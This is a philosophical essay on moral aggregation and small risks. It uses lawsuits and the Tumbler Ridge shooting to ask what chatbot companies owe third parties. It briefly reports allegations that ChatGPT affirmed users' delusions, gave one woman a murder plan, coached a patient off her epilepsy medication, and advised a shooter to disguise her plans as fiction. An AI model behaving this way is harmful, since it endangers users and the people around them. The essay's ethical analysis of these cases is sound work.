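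OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it would review the filings and that it keeps improving how ChatGPT recognises distress, calms conversations and directs people to real-world help. The allegations remain unproven. In February 2026, Murphy's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped the bank's suit with others under the name ChatGPT Product Liability Cases. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts twelve suits and reports that the judge stayed them until a trial judge took over. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) reports that families in such cases have since gone to court in San Francisco to learn whether the company can be held legally responsible.

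Soelberg's own estate has brought a separate suit in federal court, which treats him as a victim too. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause it because it overlapped with the bank's suit, but he refused in April 2026. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* quotes him as reasoning that ChatGPT might have encouraged delusions that caused Adams's death but not Soelberg's suicide, or the reverse. He added that OpenAI might have known different things about the danger to Soelberg and the danger to his mother. The risk to the user and the risk to the third party therefore need separate treatment, even when the same series of conversations preceded both deaths.

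OpenAI has gone further in its defence against three suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The first argument would not help it much against the bank, which doesn't complain that Soelberg looked up a fact. The second could matter more, because the bank's case rests partly on the claim that the product was defective. Adams is not the only third party in these lawsuits. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a personalised plan to murder him.

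### Twelve deaths a week

We can't estimate from a few lawsuits how often a chatbot contributes to a killing, so we'll use an invented figure. Suppose that each user's conversations in a given week have a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of leading to the death of a third party who would otherwise have lived. Suppose too that the chatbot saves each user five minutes a week and does no other good. With 1.2 billion users, the expected harm is twelve deaths a week, or a little over 620 a year. The number would vary from week to week, but the chance of a week without any deaths is only about six in a million.

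No single conversation looks dangerous. If each user has ten conversations a week, the chance that a given one leads to a death is one in a billion. An employee who read a thousand randomly chosen conversations a day would take about 2,700 years on average to find one that led to a death.

Many people instinctively think such a risk is too small to bother with. The de minimis principle turns this instinct into a rule that we may ignore risks below some cut-off, such as one in a million. The rule has practical appeal, because nobody could get through a day while considering every remote way they might kill someone. In this example, the weekly risk per user is a hundredth of that cut-off.

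In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit counted ignoring small chances among the common mistakes in moral mathematics. He imagined nuclear engineers who ignore any chance of one in a million or less. On any given day, each component of a reactor might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. With many components in many reactors, the engineers would soon have taken that chance a million times. Parfit allowed that people can usually ignore a tiny chance, but not when it threatens a great many people or when they take it a great many times, because the large number makes up for the small chance. The second exception applies to a chatbot company, which takes its tiny chance 1.2 billion times a week.

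Björn Lundgren and Stefánsson argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) that the principle will either tell people to ignore things they shouldn't, even somebody's certain death, or be unusable by anyone with ordinary limits of time and information. The chatbot illustrates both problems. For each user, the probability of causing a death is one in a hundred million, and a company that ignores every one of these risks ends up ignoring twelve deaths a week. A defender of the principle could try applying the cut-off to the company's total risk instead. But the company would then have to add up every way in which its decision could kill somebody, which is the work the principle was supposed to save.

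Ignoring tiny risks is still a reasonable rule of thumb for people whose choices affect few others. Someone who lends a friend a laptop needn't consider whether ChatGPT will lead the friend to commit murder. But OpenAI makes decisions that affect all of ChatGPT's users at once, and it has the resources to estimate the total risk.

### The complaint of whoever dies

Counting the twelve deaths does not settle how much they weigh against everybody's five minutes. Ex post contractualists have a clear answer, because they give full weight to the complaint of whoever dies. Scanlon took this position in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) but has since adopted the ex ante view.

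Sophia Reibetanz Moreau supported the ex post view with an example that Suikkanen retells. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it and be seriously injured. Only you can remove the mine, but you will catch pneumonia if you go out, and the injury is ten times as bad as the pneumonia. Judged ex ante, each labourer has only a 1 per cent chance of being injured, so each has a complaint a tenth as strong as yours, and you may leave the mine there. Reibetanz Moreau thinks this is wrong because you know that one of them will be injured, and not knowing which one is no reason to discount the injury.

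If this is right, running the chatbot in the example is impermissible. Someone dies each week the service runs, while shutting it down would lose each user at most five minutes, and contractualists don't add these small losses together.

The usual objection is that this reasoning forbids far too much. Elizabeth Ashford, Fried and others have pointed out that it also seems to rule out building bridges and flying aeroplanes, since these activities predictably kill people. In Frick's original version of the vaccine case, the first vaccine saves all million children but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The second carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death for each child but leaves the survivors healthy. Any parent would choose the second. But about a thousand children will then die, and a dead child has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg, so the ex post view apparently requires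 doctors to give every child the first vaccine.

Scanlon's own reply was that people may carry on a risky activity if they take reasonable precautions. Ashford and others have criticised this reply. A person who dies despite the precautions has still lost her life, and if her complaint counts at full weight, it is hard to see why the precautions were enough. Another reply is that many of these activities also save lives. Ambulances need bridges, so a ban would also lead to some deaths, and the people who died would have equally strong complaints. This reply justifies many ordinary activities, but it doesn't justify a chatbot that only saves time.

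A third reply softens the theory itself. The introduction to Rüger's thesis, *Essays in the Ethics of Distribution* (2020), defends an ex post rule that compares the expected strongest complaint against each option. Under this rule, the complaint of someone who might die counts for less if it is fairly likely that nobody will die. This changes almost nothing for ChatGPT, because in the example at least one death each week is almost certain. It does make a difference for very small services. If a chatbot has only twenty users, the chance of a death in any week is one in five million. If each death takes away forty years of life, that risk is equivalent to losing about four minutes, which is less than the five minutes each user saves. So the rule permits the service for twenty people but forbids it for a billion, even though the risk per user is the same. Worse, it would permit sixty million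 separate companies to serve twenty users each, although together they would cause the same twelve deaths a week.

### Twenty-six glass boxes

Ex ante contractualists avoid these results because they discount complaints about unlikely harms. Frick defends the discount by considering a single child, Clara, who has to choose between the two vaccines for herself. She would be sensible to take the one-in-a-thousand risk, and if she died, nobody would think she had a complaint about the choice. Frick thinks ex post contractualists can find an extra complaint in the mass programme only by pointing out that if the child who died had been luckier, some other child would have died. He doesn't see how that could strengthen the first child's own complaint.

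The argument is hard to resist when the same people bear the risk and get the benefit, but Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, shows that it has an implication contractualists should not want to accept. A villain has locked twenty-six hostages in glass boxes, twenty-five with heavy glass and the last with ordinary glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the last box, which will kill the person inside, or at the other twenty-five, which will leave those people slightly but permanently disfigured. If you refuse to choose, everyone dies. If you can see that a woman called Zeta is in the last box, contractualists will tell you to save her, because nobody else's disfigurement is nearly as bad as her death.

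If the boxes are opaque, neither you nor the hostages know who is in the last one. Rüger gives a life in full health a value of 10, a disfigured life 9.5 and death 0. If the villain shoots at the last box, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of a life worth 10, for an expected value of about 9.62. If he shoots at the others, the expected value is about 9.52. Every hostage has better prospects if the person in the last box dies, so ex ante contractualists must let that person die, only because nobody knows who it is.

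The number of hostages matters too. With twenty-one the two options tie, and with fewer the ex ante view saves the person in the last box. This is what one would get by adding up the disfigurements and comparing the total with a death. The reason is simple. Suppose that one of n people will die, that each is equally likely to be the one, that a death costs D, and that avoiding the death would cost each of them b. The ex ante contractualist compares

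D / n with b

and the utilitarian compares

D with n × b

Multiplying both sides of the first comparison by n gives the second, so the two always give the same result. Frick calls this counting the numbers without aggregating, since each person weighs only their own gains against their own risks. That description is fair, but the method doesn't give the few the protection here from the trivial interests of the many that might draw someone to contractualism.

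In *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017), Joe Horton argues that we should give up the rule of minimising the strongest individual complaint, because it faces decisive objections whether we apply it ex ante or ex post.

In the chatbot case, people also don't share the risk equally. If twelve deaths a week fell at random on the world's eight billion people, and each shortened a life by forty years, the average person would lose about two seconds of expected life a week. Almost any user would accept that in return for five minutes. But suppose that all the deaths happen in the homes of the 840,000 users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that each of these users lives with one relative. The relative's risk is then one in 70,000 a week, a loss of about five hours of expected life every week, which outweighs any user's five minutes. So the ex ante view permits the chatbot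 if one averages the risk over everybody, but condemns it if one looks at the people who actually live with the danger. The company usually doesn't know who these relatives are, although it sometimes flags a worrying account before the user attacks anyone. But it knows that they exist and can estimate how many there are.

Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, suggests that philosophers have been wrong to look for a single model of risk for every case. He would use the ex ante model where people's claims don't really conflict, because those who might lose out have a duty to waive their claims for others' sake. He would use the ex post model where a known conflict remains. This division seems sensible. A parent may well have a duty to accept a tiny risk from a vaccine that protects everyone's children, but it is much less plausible that someone who lives with a delusional son has a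 duty to accept a tiny risk from a chatbot so that strangers can finish their emails sooner.

### Adding the risk to the harm

Suikkanen tries to keep the ex post view without its absurd results. On his account, people judge a principle by how their lives go under it, but they can complain about both the harm they suffered and the risk they had to live with. A victim of Russian roulette can complain about the risk even if the gun doesn't fire, and about both the risk and the harm if it does. Contractualists can add these complaints together because they belong to the same person.

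In the vaccine case, a child who gets the first vaccine can complain about having a paralysed leg and about having been certain to get one. A child who dies after getting the second can complain about dying and about having faced a one-in-a-thousand risk of death. Suikkanen argues that the certainty of paralysis may be so much more serious than the small risk of death that the first child's combined complaint is stronger. If so, doctors are permitted to use the second vaccine after all.

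This produces the right answer, but only if complaints about risk are very strong. Rüger, discussing the same case, assumes for the sake of argument that a life with one paralysed leg is four-fifths as good as a life in full health. If a life in full health is worth 10, death is a loss of 10 and the paralysed leg is a loss of 2. To make up the difference, the complaint about facing paralysis would have to be worth more than 8, over four times as much as the paralysis itself. That is hard to believe, since facing paralysis is bad mainly because paralysis is bad. Suikkanen doesn't fix the strength of these complaints, and he counts it as an advantage that some version of his view will match whatever verdicts turn out to be correct. But this means we can't choose a version until we know which verdicts are correct.

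His proposal gives nearly the same result for the chatbot as the ordinary ex post view. A user who was certain to lose five minutes still has a trivial complaint. Only people whom the chatbot would have saved from something serious could have a complaint that competes with that of someone who dies.

### Five minutes for a billion people

The example was meant to draw a stark contrast between deaths and a small convenience. It separates the main views about aggregation quite clearly.

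Someone who accepts full aggregation will add up all the gains and losses. If an hour saved is worth as much as an hour of life, five minutes for each of 1.2 billion users comes to about 11,400 years a week, while twelve deaths take away 480 years. The benefit far outweighs the loss, and would still outweigh it if the chatbot saved each user only fifteen seconds. Supporters of this view can point out that governments make similar trades when they set speed limits, which lead to some deaths and save a great many people a little time. Critics will reply that nobody gets to enjoy the 11,400 years, because each user only finishes their emails slightly faster.

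Someone who rejects all aggregation and judges ex post will forbid the chatbot however many users it has. They will forbid it even if it also recognises early signs of stroke and saves thousands of people a week from paralysis, because death is worse than paralysis, so each of the twelve still has a stronger complaint than any one of the thousands. Most people will think that this gives the twelve too much protection.

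Limited aggregation fits the usual intuitions better. Five minutes are irrelevant next to a death, so no number of users can outweigh even one victim. Paralysis is serious enough to count, so enough cases of it can outweigh twelve deaths. Rüger defends a version on which a claim much stronger than any competing one must prevail, and otherwise we should bring about the best outcome. In practice, a company could not defend its chatbot by pointing to a billion satisfied users, but it might be able to do so with evidence that the chatbot prevents deaths and grave illnesses.

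Such evidence might exist. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. If this saved the life of one in 25 million of them, it would match the twelve deaths in the example. That need not settle the matter, because many people think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Health advice can also cause deaths. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT drew up a plan for a 31-year-old woman to stop taking her epilepsy medicine, and that she died two days after her last dose.

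In *Always Aggregate* (2018), Horton argues that limited aggregation fails in cases involving risk. Roughly, his argument is that it is reasonable to run a minute risk of death to get rid of a migraine, as people do when they drive to the chemist's for painkillers, and it seems permissible to take such a risk on someone's behalf. But if we do this for enough people, it becomes practically certain that somebody will die so that others can be spared a migraine, which limited aggregation was designed to forbid. Horton concludes that we should always aggregate. The argument is powerful, and a chatbot company could use it almost unchanged. But it is most convincing when the person who might die is also the person with the migraine. The relatives of a user in crisis are not in that position, so someone who accepts Horton's starting point for drivers could still refuse to extend it to them.

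### Deaths that nobody can trace

All of this takes the number of deaths as given, but nobody knows it. The Adams case shows why it is hard to tell whether a chatbot caused even one death. Legal Newsline's *Murderer’s estate blames talks with ChatGPT for his crime* reports that Soelberg's mental health had been getting worse since his divorce in 2018 and that he struggled with alcohol. His estate claims that the killing would not have happened without ChatGPT. But the published conversations come from what he posted on social media, and the lawyers were still seeking transcripts from the last days before the killing. Even a complete record would not show what he would have done if ChatGPT had disagreed with him, or if he had taken his suspicions to an internet forum instead.

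A court has to decide whether ChatGPT caused this particular death. Deciding whether OpenAI imposed an unjustified risk is easier in one respect, because it requires showing only that the conversations made a killing more likely. Someone could conclude that the company acted wrongly and still be unsure whether Adams would otherwise be alive.

Looking at the total doesn't solve the problem either. The world has a little over five homicides per 100,000 people a year, so if ChatGPT's users were typical of humanity, they would commit more than a thousand killings a week even if no chatbot contributed. If ChatGPT caused twelve more a week, or over six hundred a year, the total would rise by about 1 per cent, which is too little to notice in crime figures that vary by more than that anyway.

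The deaths a chatbot prevents are as hard to detect as the deaths it causes. Someone who opens ChatGPT in a rage, calms down and goes to bed will not appear in any lawsuit, and probably won't tell anyone. Lawyers look for victims and companies like to publish grateful letters, so neither the lawsuits nor the letters are a fair sample. If the chatbot talked fifteen users a week out of killing someone, it would be saving lives on balance, but that would also be hard to detect.

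A company can judge a particular design without knowing the balance. It can test how often a model agrees with a delusion, or encourages a user's suspicion of a named relative, and compare that with another version without waiting for anyone to die. The bank alleges that OpenAI stopped requiring ChatGPT to challenge false premises. If that is true, keeping the requirement would have meant a chatbot that had almost all the same uses but was sometimes less pleasant to talk to. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, which critics had called overly agreeable, from its consumer app in February 2026, six months after Adams died. Restoring the requirement earlier would have inconvenienced most users very little, and even someone who counts every minute of that inconvenience would have had reason to restore it if this made such killings noticeably less likely.

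## Flagged chatbot accounts: when a risk attaches to a known person

A chatbot company usually can't predict which users will hurt somebody, but its monitoring sometimes flags an account that looks dangerous. In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia, Canada. The company did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. The attack injured another 27 people, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*.

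Once OpenAI had banned the account, it faced a risk from a particular user as well as from unknown people among its hundreds of millions of users. It had to judge how likely she was to attack someone and what it owed to the people she might hurt.

### The ban and the decision not to report

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon. An automated system had detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned it but found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. A few days earlier, the company had given further reasons for caution in a statement published in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026). It said that unannounced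 police visits can distress the account holder and that reporting users raises privacy concerns.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary wrote that it did so several months before her letter, because someone planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot. She said that OpenAI would refer the same account if it discovered it today. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, still requires an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, so the change is mainly in what evidence can meet that test. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

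The ban achieved little because Van Rootselaar had a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police.

British Columbia has sued OpenAI and Altman in California, alleging negligence among other things. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*, the province claims that the reviewers thought the user posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that OpenAI's leadership declined. The article reports 37 other American lawsuits over the shooting. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a federal judge ordered the release of the chat logs, with limited redactions, on 3 December 2026. Her ruling did not address liability, and the Royal Canadian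 Mounted Police were still investigating the attack.

The province's claim that a warning would have prevented the shooting remains unproven. The police already knew of Van Rootselaar's mental health problems and had once removed guns from the home, which were later returned, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny*. A report from OpenAI would have told them more, but we can't know what they would have done with it.

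### One person, many probabilities

To judge how dangerous Van Rootselaar was in June 2025, OpenAI would have needed to estimate the probability that she would attack someone. Any estimate runs into the reference-class problem again, because she belonged to several groups and a different share of each goes on to kill. She was a ChatGPT user, a teenager with mental health problems, someone whose home the police had taken guns from, and someone a company had banned over violent conversations.

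The narrowest group that fits everything known about her may provide too little data to estimate her risk. There may have been nobody else in the world with her exact combination of traits, and a group of one has no useful accident record. Combining the rates of larger groups doesn't reliably give the rate for people who belong to all of them. Suppose that one in 1,000 people banned over violent chats later attacks someone, and that one in 100,000 people who write violent fiction does. These figures don't determine the rate among people banned over violent fiction, which could be lower or higher than both.

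Choosing a referral standard partly means choosing a reference class. Users who name a target, a weapon and a date form a small group that is probably quite dangerous. If reviewers stop requiring these details, they will report a larger group that is less dangerous on average but includes attackers who keep their plans to themselves. In either group, the share of members who go on to attack is not the true probability that a particular member will.

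### Doomed victims and unlucky ones

A group defined by every relevant fact about one person might have a rate of harm of either zero or one. This suggests an objection to the idea of a tiny individual risk. If the facts already determine who will be harmed, one person faces certain harm and everyone else faces none. The risk looks small and widely shared only because we don't know who that person is.

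The philosopher Michael Otsuka examines this objection through a sequence of cases, which Steuwer (2021) retells and extends in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*. In each case, a comet carrying a deadly pathogen is heading for the United States, and the government can stop it in two ways. The first will make Bob Johnson, who lives in Florida, lose his leg. The second puts forty million Californians at some risk of death. The cases differ only in how the second option puts them at risk.

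In Dust, a cloud over California will kill exactly one person, who has a rare genetic predisposition, but nobody knows who that person is. In Wheel, a giant roulette wheel drops a ball that kills one Californian, and nothing determines beforehand where the ball will land. In Guns, a separate gun points at each Californian and has an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing, so several people could die, or none. Steuwer adds Gas, in which a gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing everyone in the state.

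On the available evidence, each Californian's risk is one in forty million and the expected harm is one death in every case. An ex ante contractualist who goes by this evidence will always spare Bob's leg, since people run many risks at least that large without a thought. Otsuka finds this hard to accept in Dust. The small complaints there come from one real person who is going to die, unlike the annoyance of millions of television viewers, which adds up to no one person's suffering. He thinks the government should let Bob lose his leg in Wheel too, because somebody will certainly die there as well.

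Steuwer agrees about Dust but not about Wheel. "The Californian with the predisposition" already refers to a particular person, who can object to being made certain to die. "The Californian whom the ball will hit" doesn't refer to anyone yet, because the ball could hit any Californian. So in Wheel no actual person can complain of more than a one-in-forty-million chance of death, and the government may spare Bob's leg. Steuwer calls this view objective ex ante contractualism, because it discounts a complaint for real chance but not for our ignorance of who will be harmed. He calls the victim in Dust doomed and the victim in Wheel luckless.

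Steuwer supports the distinction with a story from the Second World War, although Anatol Rapoport, who told it, could not vouch for its truth. Pilots at an Allied base in the Pacific had a one-in-four chance of surviving their missions. Under another plan, half of them, chosen by lot, would have flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, and the rest would not have had to fly. The plan would have doubled each pilot's chance of survival before the lots were drawn, but the pilots rejected it. Steuwer thinks the best explanation is that they objected to dooming people. He says the plan would be just as bad if the pilots took off without knowing which planes carried the extra bombs.

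This explains why the plan is repellent, but seventy-five out of a hundred pilots die under the ordinary system, compared with fifty under the plan. As with the lottery for medical experiments, everyone has reason to favour the plan until the draw.

The distinction also depends on there being real chances. If the laws of physics determine everything, the ball in Wheel was always going to hit a particular person, and all victims are doomed. Steuwer replies that the level of description matters. The exact motion of every particle may settle how a coin will land, but the history of the world described in terms of people and ordinary objects doesn't, and people make decisions at that level. Nobody can choose the force of a coin flip to the fifth decimal place. This account is reasonable for coins but harder to apply to genes, because Steuwer has to count a hidden predisposition among the facts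 at this level while leaving out the hidden forces on a coin, and it isn't obvious where to draw the line.

On his view, most victims of violence are probably luckless. In June 2025, as far as anyone has established, Van Rootselaar had not settled on attacking that school on that day, so no child there was certain to die. Once someone buys a gun and chooses a date, an attack becomes much more likely, and the people who will be in the building face a large objective risk. A company that waits until the risk attaches to particular victims may have only hours left to warn them, which may be too late to help.

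### Whether a known victim should count for more

People often spend much more to rescue a trapped miner than to prevent several deaths in future accidents. Many philosophers regard this as a bias, because the future victims will be just as real. Contractualists can defend this preference better than most, since they require an act to be justifiable to each person separately.

Steuwer imagines the president addressing the person who is about to die, either as Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara or as the Californian with the genetic predisposition, whoever that is. He thinks the two speeches are equally good because each is meant for one person, and a name and date of birth add nothing morally important. Frick disagrees, and would treat the case as one of many small risks if identifying the victim is impossible or too burdensome. Steuwer replies that contractualism is about whether an act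 could be justified to someone, even if nobody can find her. He says a speech to whoever the roulette ball will hit is different because it has no particular listener when the president acts.

Ignorance can also hide a conflict between people's interests. A doctor has two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, with different diseases, and has to give both the same treatment. She knows that it will help one and fail the other, but she doesn't know who has which disease. Their prospects are therefore identical when she considers each patient separately, and their interests seem to agree. Steuwer is surely right that she shouldn't ignore the conflict. A chatbot company makes the same mistake if it averages the danger to the relatives of users in crisis over the whole public.

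Caspar Hare's work on what he calls merely statistical people raises a further difficulty. In a simplified version of one of his cases, you can go north and save one person for certain, or go south and flip a coin to decide which of two other people you save. Suppose you go north. If the flip is truly undetermined, there is no fact about how the coin would have landed. Neither person in the south can then truthfully say that you would have saved her, so it is hard to say whom you failed.

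But each of them did lose a 50 per cent chance of rescue, and Steuwer thinks this may be enough to make going south the right choice. Limited aggregation lets us add together two complaints about losing a 50 per cent chance, because they are close enough in strength to one complaint about losing a certain rescue. Going south would also distribute the chances more equally, and that decides the matter in its favour. So even a theory that gives special weight to particular people need not always favour the one whose rescue is certain.

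But it often will. Suppose the wheel drops ten balls instead of one. Each Californian's risk is still only one in four million, so Steuwer would permit the government to let ten people die to save Bob's leg. His best argument is that none of those Californians could have refused to run such a risk for Bob. If Bob needed an ambulance, each of them would have to call one, even at a one-in-four-million risk that it would skid and kill the caller. He also accepts that with enough statistical victims, the numbers should override individual complaints.

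The ambulance argument shows that each risk is reasonable by itself, but ten people still die. The government is deciding for all forty million people at once and knows this will happen. Ten deaths seem a great deal to accept for the sake of a leg, and it is hard to see why the victims should matter so much less because the spin of a wheel will determine who they are.

Ex post contractualists usually criticize this bias, but they don't escape it entirely. They want to give full weight to whoever will be worst off. In Gas, however, all Californians live or die together, so the worst-off person has only a one-in-forty-million chance of dying. To treat Gas as seriously as Wheel, ex post contractualists would have to add up forty million tiny complaints, which is the kind of aggregation they set out to avoid. Otherwise they too must sometimes count an expected death for less than the certain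 death of someone they can name.

Even if every death matters equally, we can have practical reasons to concentrate on a known person, because knowing who is involved makes protection much easier. If a company knows which user is threatening his sister, one phone call may remove most of the danger to her. Without knowing who he is, the company might have to change the service for everyone to reduce the same danger.

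### A million false alarms

How much a company knows about one user depends on how accurate its detector is, and detectors of rare events produce many false alarms. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, of whom 100 will attack somebody in the coming year. Its detector flags 90 per cent of future attackers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the accuracy rates are rather generous.

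| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers | 90 | 10 |
| Everyone else | about 1.2 million | about 1,198.8 million |

The chance that a flagged person is a future attacker is

90 / (90 + 1,200,000) ≈ 0.0075%

or about one in 13,000. The flag is informative, since the chance for an average user is only one in 12 million and the flag has multiplied it by about 900. But more than 99.99 per cent of the flagged people are innocent.

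If the police visited all of them, the visits might do more harm than the attacks. Suppose the visits would stop half of the 90 attacks, and that each would have killed two people. The 1.2 million visits would then save 90 lives. If one visit in 13,000 led to a death, perhaps because an officer shot a frightened person or the shock drove someone to suicide, the policy would cause as many deaths as it prevented. It would also frighten more than a million people who had done nothing.

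Human reviewers can greatly improve these odds. Reviewing 1.2 million flagged accounts at five minutes each would take 100,000 hours, or a year's work for about sixty people, which a large company could easily afford. If the reviewers clear 99.9 per cent of the innocent users and keep 90 per cent of the attackers flagged, about 1,200 innocent people and 81 attackers remain, so roughly one in sixteen is an attacker. Most people would want the police to look into a group like that.

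This calculation is weak because reviewers read the same words as the detector. If the detector mistakes a dark short story for a real plan, a reviewer may too, and both may miss a real attacker who presents her plans as fiction. Global News repeats a report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to do this on her second account.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its own referrals are closer to one in sixteen or one in 13,000. Two hundred referrals in a quarter is about one for every six million weekly users. That rate suggests a fairly strict filter, but it doesn't show whether the filter is accurate. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for the number. Judging it would require knowing how many accounts the reviewers examined, how often the police found a real threat, and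 how many attackers were missed. OpenAI has promised its first report on violence prevention for early 2027.

### The duty to warn

The best-known legal model for this problem comes from California. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student in Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't give her name, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request the campus police briefly detained Poddar, but released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later he killed her.

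Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) the state's Supreme Court ruled that therapists can owe a duty to people who aren't their patients. If a therapist concludes that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to another person, or should have concluded this by the standards of the profession, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That can mean warning the victim or telling the police.

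The same court limited the duty four years later in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*. The county had released a young offender who had said he would kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood. Within a day he killed a young boy. The court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents, because the offender had not threatened an identifiable victim. It also doubted that a general warning would have helped much.

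This gives identified victims a legal protection that statistical victims lack. The distinction makes some sense for warnings to victims, since nobody can warn a person they can't identify, but much less for reports to the police, who can investigate a dangerous person without knowing who is at risk. According to the Mother Jones report, Van Rootselaar's first account discussed attacking a famous mall. If so, a warning to the apparent target would have gone to the wrong people, but a report about the account holder could have sent the police to the house where the killings began.

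OpenAI also differs from a therapist. A therapist has professional training and may talk to a patient for months, and the patient has usually sought help from that therapist. OpenAI's reviewers see a few conversations that a program has selected from an enormous number. Psychiatrists protested at the time of *Tarasoff* that even they couldn't reliably predict violence, and a reviewer with a transcript will usually be in a worse position. So a rule requiring a company to report every user who might be dangerous would produce something like the million false alarms.

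But a company can't use the false alarms to justify ignoring the cases that survive careful review. If there is a one-in-sixteen chance that a user is about to kill someone, the people around that user have a much stronger complaint against the company's silence than the user has against a visit. The visit can be frightening and even dangerous, but an innocent person will usually recover from it. If British Columbia can prove that trained reviewers judged the account a credible threat and recommended a referral, that would strongly suggest this case belonged in the smaller group that survives review. It would then be hard to defend requiring that the threat also be imminent, because someone could have intervened during the eight months between the ban and the attack.

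Other users have a stake in privacy too, because a company has to scan everyone's conversations to find users to flag. Some people tell a chatbot things they would tell nobody else. If they expect to be reported, some will stop, and those who might have calmed down after talking about their anger will lose that chance. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer, warned in The Straits Times against letting AI companies become "a private surveillance wing of law enforcement". A high bar for referrals, with outside checks on how the company applies it, seems better than having no referrals at all.

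### Choosing not to look

OpenAI is in a difficult legal position partly because it examined the account. The province can cite the flag, the reviewers and their alleged advice. If the company had never monitored conversations for violence, this evidence would not exist. A law that held companies responsible only for dangers they knew about would give them a reason to know as little as possible. *Tarasoff* partly avoids this because its standard is what a competent therapist should have concluded, but a court would have to decide what a competent chatbot company looks for.

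Some ex ante views create the same incentive not to identify the victim, as with the genetic test in the vaccine example. Frick can avoid this because he discounts the victim's complaint only where identifying her is impossible or too burdensome, so a company that could easily identify her must count her complaint in full. Steuwer avoids the problem in cases like Dust by giving the doomed person a full complaint whether or not anyone has identified her.

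His solution is less useful for chatbots, because what a user will do in eight months may not yet be determined. It is better to judge the company by the evidence it could reasonably have obtained. Otherwise it could excuse itself by not looking, like a driver who shuts her eyes and then says she saw no pedestrians.

Respect for privacy is sometimes a good reason not to search conversations for threats. A company might encrypt conversations so that even its own staff can't read them, which would protect people hiding from violent partners as well as people planning violence. But if a company analyses conversations to improve its product or choose advertisements, it can't easily claim that privacy is its reason for not searching them for threats.

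OpenAI already scans conversations for signs of violence, so the question is how far it should follow up on what it finds. After the ban in June 2025, the most useful check was for a new account by the same person. OpenAI had a system for detecting such accounts, but it failed. British Columbia says the company held her name, email address and IP addresses for both accounts. Checking new accounts against those of people already banned for violence would intrude much less on other users than reading everyone's messages more closely.

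## AI agents that take risks on people's behalf

A chatbot contributes to a killing only if a person acts, but AI agents can do harm more directly because they book flights, trade shares, drive cars and carry out other tasks with little supervision. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk they may take.

An AI agent can know what a user wants without knowing how much risk the user would take to get it. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) imagine two people, Nate and Kate, who both like one restaurant more than twice as much as another. The better one takes no reservations, and each of them has a 50 per cent chance of getting a table. Nate tries his luck and Kate books the other place. They agree about the food and the odds, and neither is making a mistake. Nate is risk-neutral, so he picks the option with the best average result, while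 Kate is risk-averse and will accept a worse average result in return for more certainty. An assistant arranging dinner for both of them would need to know about this difference.

### The moral proxy problem

When an AI agent acts for people, it is unclear whose attitude to risk should count. The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls this the moral proxy problem. The agent might stand in for its user or for the worker it replaces, each of whom faces one decision at a time. Or it might stand in for a designer or regulator, who settles thousands of decisions at once by choosing how every copy behaves.

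Thoma gives the example of a program that must send its only rescue team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 per cent chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. The second option saves 1.5 people on average, but many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma thinks this is neither irrational nor immoral. If the chance of saving the three were only 34 per cent, the second option would still save slightly more people on average, but it would be even harder to blame someone for choosing the first.

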